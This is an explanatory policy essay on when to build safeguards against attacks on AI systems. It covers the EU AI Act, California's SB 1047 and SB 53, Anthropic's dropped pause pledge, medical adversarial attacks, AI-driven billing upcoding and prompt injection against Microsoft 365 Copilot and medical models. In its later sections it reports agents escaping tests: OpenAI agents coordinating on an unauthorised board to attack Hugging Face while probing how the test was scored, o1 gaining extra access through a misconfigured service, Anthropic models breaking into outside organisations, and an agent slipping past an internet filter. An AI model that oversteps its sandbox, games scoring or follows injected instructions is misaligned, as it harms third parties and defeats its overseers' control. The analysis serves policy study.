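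Sites do change their password rules. Alroomi and Li cite an earlier survey of 69 sites, 45% of which changed their policies between 2007 and 2009, and many of those changes added requirements. Managers look careful when they add a security rule and may be blamed for the next break-in if they remove one. Other organisations had also copied the old advice into their own standards. Version 4.0 of the payment card industry's security standard, published in 2022, still required passwords to contain both letters and digits. Where a password was the only protection, the standard also required changing it every 90 days unless the company continuously assessed the account's risk.

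### Encryption that was weak by law

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption. Exported products that used RSA, a common way of setting up secure connections, had to limit its keys to 512 bits. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains that officials considered such keys strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the government to break. Software makers added "export modes" to their products so that American servers could still connect with foreign browsers.

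The US government lifted most of its export limits on strong encryption in 2000, but nobody had to remove the weak modes that software had included to comply with them. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key, the kind these modes used, within hours for as little as $100, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck.

FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015, exploited the leftover export modes. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening message to request an export mode, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Bugs in Safari, Internet Explorer and several other browsers made them accept this weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. Some servers used the same weak key for a long time, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

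Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable on the day of the announcement. Among the million most popular domains, the figure was 9.6%. A week later, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still vulnerable.

Two months later, researchers published Logjam, an attack on another method of agreeing on keys. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself. The server signed its reply, but the signature didn't cover which mode it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export reply as an ordinary one. About 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of them used one of two 512-bit prime numbers, one of which came built into a popular web server. After a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break individual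 connections in about a minute.

Unlike a safeguard, these export limits were meant to keep encryption weak. An obsolete AI filter would usually be less dangerous than deliberately weakened encryption, but it could still do harm. For example, a forgotten filter that reads every letter a hospital receives is one more program that attackers could take over.

Many operators acted quickly once somebody had demonstrated the danger. Durumeric and colleagues later recorded that the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%, although the share for popular domains had fallen only to 8.5%. Most of the operators who switched off the old modes could easily have done so at any time in the previous fifteen years.

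### Attacks named in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most prominent law that requires protection against adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It then lists attacks that developers must address where appropriate:

- manipulation of the training data, or of ready-made components used in training
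- inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had a shorter version of this list. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, and the final text still doesn't mention it.

Article 15 very probably covers prompt injection. Its opening requirement fits the attack well, because a stranger who plants text on a web page is an unauthorised third party who alters the agent's output by exploiting a weakness. A lawyer could argue that prompt injection falls outside the words "make a mistake", since a language model that obeys a hidden instruction is following instructions, as its developer trained it to do. But the list containing those words is open-ended, because it describes what the protections must "include".

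The dermatologist's case has the opposite problem. She may not count as an unauthorised third party, because the clinic authorises her to submit photographs, but the static she adds to them is a standard adversarial example.

The bigger gap is that Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. If a company sells the mole classifier as a diagnostic device, the Act will normally treat it as high-risk. An insurer's program for approving payments is harder to classify, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but not claims. An agent that reads email and books travel for an ordinary business would usually fall outside the category, so Article 15 would not apply even if the threat from prompt injection were severe.

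Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against theft and other security breaches. This may help the travel agent indirectly, but the company that connects it to a payment tool has no corresponding duty under Article 15.

### A target that kept moving

Leicht uses the AI Act as his main example of lawmakers regulating a technology that had already changed. The first drafts dealt mainly with systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. Attention then shifted to general-purpose models, and negotiators added a chapter on them late in the process. Under that chapter, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

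Developers soon began to get better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, and they released improvements continuously instead of in a few large launches. Leicht thinks this made duties based on training computation, or on a single moment of release, "onerous and confusing". Officials used a voluntary Code of Practice to adjust these duties.

His account shows how hard it is to choose a target, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it is to change one. Legislators made the largest change, adding the chapter on general-purpose models, while the Act was still a draft. The Act also lets the Commission amend the $10^{25}$ threshold without a new law, and a code of practice is easier to revise than a statute.

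A threshold can become too broad as well as too narrow. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 will cost $25 million in 2028, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Dickinson and Frazier warn that provisions meant for the largest models will therefore come to cover ordinary ones. The o1-mini example showed the opposite error, where a capable model falls below the threshold.

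The first real test of whether the EU could change the Act came before most of it applied. The duties for high-risk uses, including Article 15, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

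The Omnibus took eight months, which is fast for European legislation, so the Act is easier to amend than its critics sometimes suggest. In the rules on attacks against AI, though, the Omnibus mainly changed the dates. The Commission's proposal did not change Article 15's list of attacks. The final law did change the content of other parts of the Act, most visibly by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people or child sexual abuse material.

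The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. A European standard is supposed to define what that means in practice, and a company that follows it can generally presume that it complies with the law. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. By then, the standards bodies had adopted emergency measures to finish the most delayed documents, aiming to have them ready around the end of 2026.

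Postponing an early rule is a fairly easy way to undo it, but it doesn't help companies that have already spent money preparing. It also leaves the original threat model unchanged. An engineer who wanted prompt injection added to Article 15 would be no closer to getting it in July 2026 than a year earlier.

### Two bills in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Both bills apply to developers of very large models, but one would have been much harder to undo than the other.

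| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than $10^{26}$ calculations and $100 million in training | More than $10^{26}$ calculations, with most duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Security | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse, and a way to shut the model down | Describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights |
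| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Who can change the compute threshold | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Leicht adds that its thresholds would have been hard to apply to the leading models of 2025. SB 53 kept a compute threshold. It partly fixes the problem by counting later training as well as the original run, but it still leaves out the compute a model uses while answering.

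SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties, had the more flexible threshold because an agency could have changed the number of calculations without a vote. Correcting an error in SB 53 would take new legislation. But if SB 53 covers the wrong company, that company mostly has to publish documents, whereas SB 1047 might have required it to withhold a model or pay for annual audits. Neither bill names a particular defence. Under SB 53, a developer that learns of a new attack can rewrite its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

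Even a duty to write documents can outlast its usefulness. Dickinson and Frazier cite the environmental impact statements that US agencies must prepare, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million each. The Government Accountability Office found little information about the costs and benefits of these reviews, but the requirement remains. SB 53's documents should be much cheaper, so the legislature has less reason to repeal the requirement quickly if some of them turn out to be useless.

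### Rules that officials revise often

The examples so far may make rules seem more permanent than they usually are, since people tell stories about the ones that lasted too long. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) studied 183 rules at three US agencies and found 462 later revisions, about 2.5 per rule. Agencies made many of these revisions without any formal requirement to review old rules.

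This is good evidence against the idea that officials write a rule and then forget it, but it doesn't show that they fix the right mistakes. A revision may correct a small detail while leaving a poor approach in place. Much of the pressure to revise also came from the groups the rules affected. An industry that spends millions on a useless safeguard has a strong reason to lobby for its removal, whereas a bad password rule wastes only a few minutes for each of millions of users, who have little reason to complain to NIST.

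The study also concerns agency rules, not statutes. It gives some support to laws that state a general duty and leave the details to a regulator, because the regulator can revise those details without asking the legislature.

### A promise that was easy to drop

A voluntary safeguard can be too easy to undo. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early set of if-then commitments. The company promised to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

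Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The company also said that the science of testing models had left it unsure whether some had reached the policy's triggers. It added that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. It replaced the old promise with public safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

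Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought the change understandable but worrying. He welcomed the extra reporting but feared that without fixed triggers, the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. A more basic criticism is that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and rivals are close behind, so dropping it under those conditions removes most of the promise's value.

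Both arguments have some merit. If a pause by one company would make the world less safe, Anthropic was right to correct its policy, and being able to correct it was an advantage. But Anthropic made that judgment itself and had a commercial interest in the answer, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or abandoned a safeguard.

Much of the benefit of being able to change course is lost if people also abandon the safeguards that were right. In the insurer's model, if a safeguard has an even chance of disappearing before the expected attack arrives, it is worth no more, on average, than one that stops the attack half the time. That lower effectiveness raised the break-even for the easily removed safeguard from 33% to 57%, not far below the 64% for one that is hard to remove.

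SB 53 is a partial remedy. Under it, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework and must explain any important change. But the developer can weaken the framework first and publish its reasons afterwards. A rule that made weaker versions take effect only after six months would give outsiders time to object, while letting the developer add protections immediately.

### Which features make a rule hard to change

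The rules differ most obviously in who has to agree to a change. Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone, NIST had to consult the public, and the EU needed the agreement of its Parliament and member states. But a rule's legal form is a poor guide to how long it lasts in practice. The Omnibus changed a statute within eight months, while NIST's guideline still shaped websites' login pages after NIST had reversed it, even though most websites had never been obliged to follow it. A regulator that publishes advice should therefore expect other organisations to copy it into contracts, audits and software, where the regulator can't revise it.

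It also matters whether the rule names a method or describes the result. A rule that passwords must contain a capital letter helps little once attackers know where people put it. A duty to "resist attempts to alter the system's outputs" can cover attacks that nobody had named when lawmakers wrote it. But Dickinson and Frazier point out that courts still struggle to apply the US Copyright Act of 1976 to AI, even though it protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Companies that face a broad duty also want to know exactly how to comply, so somebody writes a detailed standard that names methods again. The standard is at least easier to replace than the law, provided the law doesn't refer to one fixed edition of it.

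The number of adopters may matter most, because each has to drop the rule separately. Suppose 100,000 organisations follow an obsolete rule, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it every year. After five years about 33,000 would still follow it, and after ten years nearly 11,000. If they all used software from the same ten suppliers, those suppliers could remove the rule in an ordinary update. But they could spread a new mistaken rule just as quickly, so a regulator that relies on them would be wise to test a safeguard at a few organisations first.

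## Does a warning come before serious harm?

Lawmakers who worry that a rule will be hard to undo can wait and learn from a small attack what the rule should cover, but this works only if the first attack anyone notices is small.

In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues called health care "a plausible ground zero" for adversarial attacks outside the laboratory. So far, the evidence supports this prediction better for medical billing than for medical images.

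### Medical images

Four years after that article, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reviewed research on attacks against software that reads images of the eye. The review found many successful laboratory attacks, but no description of one outside the laboratory anywhere in medicine. This is weak evidence about other specialities, because the search was for open-access papers about eyes. Insurance fraud is also more likely to appear in court files than in a medical journal.

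Zbrzezny and Grzybowski offered to test several companies' commercial models jointly with them, and explained that a successful attack would show how to improve the product. None of the companies agreed. The researchers could have sent altered pictures through the companies' ordinary interfaces, but this would have been expensive, somebody might have noticed, and they could not have published the results. An insurer can therefore infer little from the lack of known cases about how easily someone could fool the products on sale.

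Finlayson did not expect many attacks of this kind soon. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, he ranked them well below other problems with medical machine learning, such as using a classifier on patients unlike those in its training data. He thought doctors would hesitate to send an insurer a plainly fraudulent image, for legal and moral reasons, but he expected many to be comfortable with subtler tricks. On attacks meant to hurt patients, he noted that people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few had seemed interested in doing it.

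On images, then, the people who wanted to wait have the better record so far.

### Hospital bills

In billing, by contrast, manipulation was already common in 2019. Finlayson and colleagues described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and called upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one the doctor performed, "rampant". They predicted that adversarial methods could let billing teams upcode on a larger scale without setting off insurers' fraud detectors. Finlayson also knew of providers already investing heavily in software to optimise their claims.

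Hospitals now use AI for something close to this. Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026) explains that the software searches laboratory results and doctors' notes for secondary conditions that staff may not have recorded, such as anaemia after an operation. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, sorts hospital stays into three levels of severity and pays a different amount for each. One extra diagnosis can therefore raise the payment without any change in treatment.

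In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, estimated that this had cost its members an extra $942 million between 2023 and 2025. For example, the share of major bowel operations that hospitals billed at the highest level of complexity rose from 20.2% to 22.7%. The association argued that if patients had really been sicker, they would also have received more treatment. At the hospitals where coding had grown fastest, doctors diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than at similar hospitals, but 16.9% of the patients they diagnosed had a transfusion, compared with 19.3% at the similar hospitals.

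Those percentages are less damning than they look. If both groups of hospitals treat equal numbers of patients, the other group diagnoses 138 with anaemia for every 100 diagnosed by the ordinary group. About 23 of the 138 get a transfusion, compared with about 19 of the 100. That is about four more transfusions for 38 extra diagnoses, as one would expect if software were finding mild anaemia that doctors used to leave off the record. Those patients would really have the condition, but it might cost the hospital very little to treat.

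The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) offers another explanation, pointing out that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who still stay overnight are sicker on average. The software's makers argue that it corrects years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). The link to AI is also partly an inference. The insurers' earlier analysis, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, supported it by noting that the rise in complex codes matched vendors' announcements and hospitals' answers to surveys.

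Researchers without a direct stake in the dispute have found a smaller effect, though for a different tool. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors who used AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the notes, increased their billing by an amount worth about $3,044 a year each. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Part of the increase came from seeing slightly more patients, but the researchers could not tell whether the rest came from extra care, better records or upcoding.

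Finlayson's definition of an adversarial attack depends on intent. Under that definition, a hospital that searches a patient's record for whatever code will make the insurer's software pay more is attacking the software, even if the code is accurate. But the insurer asked for a complete list of diagnoses, and a hospital that supplies one is following the rules. Finlayson and colleagues were right that money would drive both sides to use AI against each other. But nobody in this dispute has shown that hospitals are automatically searching for inputs that a fraud detector will miss, which is the more advanced technique Finlayson and colleagues had in mind.

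Insurers began cutting payments before the question was settled. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically paying many claims for complex visits at one level lower, unless the notes clearly supported the higher level. By the following spring, TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* described across-the-board reductions by insurers. An insurer can introduce such a cut without knowing which hospitals are exaggerating, but the cut also underpays honest doctors with very sick patients. Dai and colleagues warn that doctors who adopt the software late may miss the extra income and still face the lower rates. They suggest random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed notes, which would be fairer but slower.

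This case favours waiting for a warning before building safeguards. Each inflated bill did limited damage, the total became visible in insurers' accounts, and a response followed within about three years.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection already had a name by late 2022, but companies went on connecting language models to email and private files.

A serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant for office work, became public in June 2025. The security company Aim Security had found that an outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak information from a company's files, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. Aim Security had told Microsoft privately in January, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before the announcement. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

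This was close to an ideal warning, because the people who found the flaw did not want to exploit it. But Microsoft fixed only one route into one product, and before the fix, customers who had not limited what their assistants could read were exposed.

An attack could also do much worse harm than leaking files. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real patients' notes and hostile instructions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs for 0.5% of the notes normally and 81% under attack. The newer GPT-4o did so for 61% under attack, although it was no more robust overall. Yang and colleagues wrote the hostile instructions directly into the prompt, so an attacker who could only plant text in a referral letter would probably succeed less often.

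### Agents that left their tests

Attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

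METR investigated separately and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The threat models in the 2019 article all involve a person who crafts an input to deceive a machine, so none of them fits this case. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the model acted without instruction. A filter for hostile text would not have stopped the agents, because nobody had deceived them. Better isolation would have helped, and so would an alarm when the agents began to communicate.

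Other researchers had foreseen the general problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described systems that find a way to score well without doing what their designers wanted, and asked how to stop a system from causing damage while it pursues a goal. There was also a small warning in 2024, when OpenAI tested o1 and the computer that the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured service on the machine running the test and used it to get the answer another way. OpenAI reported this in the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), where it judged the behaviour benign but noted that the model had gained extra access to reach its goal.

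In hindsight, o1's behaviour looks like an early version of what happened in July 2026. At the time it was one odd result among many, harmed nobody, and stayed inside OpenAI's systems. People who rely on small incidents to decide when to act also have to recognise which ones matter.

Developers also have to hear about the warnings. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest break-in in April. According to the Anadolu Agency, one of the models had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The Hugging Face attack was already over when Anthropic made this disclosure. An earlier report might have prompted OpenAI to check how well it had isolated its own agents.

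Both companies responded quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests. The July attack was a clear warning to OpenAI, but two months of work afterwards were not enough to contain every agent. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

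### How much time there was

The table below sets the date when somebody first described each threat beside what happened later.

| Threat | Described | Observed | Known harm | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered medical images | 2018 | No real case found by 2023 | None | No attack to respond to |
| AI-assisted billing | 2019 | 2023–2025 | $942 million, by insurers' disputed estimate | Under three years to automatic cuts |
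| Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2022 | January 2025 | None, according to Microsoft | About five months to a fix |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 2016, in general terms | July 2026 | Break-in at one company | Nine days until OpenAI traced it |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems | 2016, in general terms | From April 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations | About three months to disclosure |

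Someone described each of these threats at least two years before it appeared, which seems to favour early defence. But researchers have also described many attacks that nobody has yet used, and a table of known cases omits most of them.

It also leaves out every attack that succeeded without anyone noticing. Security researchers usually report the flaws they find, while criminals keep quiet.

Some attacks on medical models would be especially hard to notice. Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on examples that discouraged vaccination. When given patients' notes, it then recommended vaccines only 20% of the time, while a version trained on honest examples almost always recommended them. Yet it scored 79% on a standard set of medical exam questions, close to the other version's 82%. A hospital that used those questions to check the model would probably have approved it.

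How often a small attack gives the first warning depends on how visible small attacks are. Suppose there are $n$ small attacks for every large one, in random order, and people notice a share $q_s$ of the small ones and $q_l$ of the large ones. The chance that the first attack they notice is a small one is

$$\frac{n q_s}{n q_s + q_l}$$

If there are 19 small attacks for every large one, and people notice 90% of the large ones and half of the small ones, the first attack they notice will be small 91% of the time. If they notice only 5% of the small ones, the figure falls to 51%. In the insurer's model, the average loss from the first visible attack would then rise from about 60 to about 250. The break-even probability for a safeguard that is hard to remove would fall from 46% to 20%.

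People who would rather wait to build safeguards have a strong reason to support rules that require companies to report small incidents. Those rules would not help against an attacker, such as a foreign state with a hidden backdoor, who saves the method for one large attack.

### Improvising a response

A government that sees a warning also needs a useful way to respond. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that the US government responded badly in an easy case and will face harder ones.

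The easy case was Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Companies with early access warned that the model could threaten critical infrastructure. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to show it their models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

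Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the Mythos case easy because defenders could use the model too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. A model that helped someone design a biological weapon would leave much less room to improvise, because governments need far longer to develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. They might also have no remedy after a developer released a dangerous open model, since attackers can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

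Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect unprepared officials to overreact. A government with no way to test an open model may see a ban as its only option. If officials respond only to dangers they happen to hear about, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has a reason to keep quiet. They therefore want the government to expand its testing institute now, screen orders for synthetic genetic material, and watch for outbreaks.

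Some opponents, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks, dismiss most of these dangers as hypothetical. That argument has become harder to defend, and Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". A better argument is that the improvised response to Mythos did limited damage. The ban lasted only a few weeks, and companies repaired their software in the meantime. A permanent review system might have delayed many harmless models for longer.

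Leicht's own essay, *Locked Down*, strengthens this objection. He writes that American restrictions on AI tend to begin as an overreaction, shrink after protests, and then partly stay in force. He expects that once the National Security Agency sees new models before anyone else, officials will realise they can delay a release by taking longer over the tests. A government that prepares to regulate may therefore regulate more than the danger requires.

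Leicht still concludes that Congress should act soon. He fears that a law passed during a crisis would give the executive even more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks. He would also give much of the testing to independent organisations, so that intelligence agencies could not claim to be the only ones who understand the models.

The objection is strong against an office that can delay the release of an AI model, but weak against stockpiling masks or watching for outbreaks. Those measures give officials no new control over AI developers and would also help in a natural epidemic. They take the longest to put in place, so they are the riskiest to postpone until a warning arrives.

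The same applies on a smaller scale to a hospital whose agent writes prescriptions. The hospital can withdraw the agent's access within minutes of a warning, but it will still need enough doctors and pharmacists to do the work by hand.
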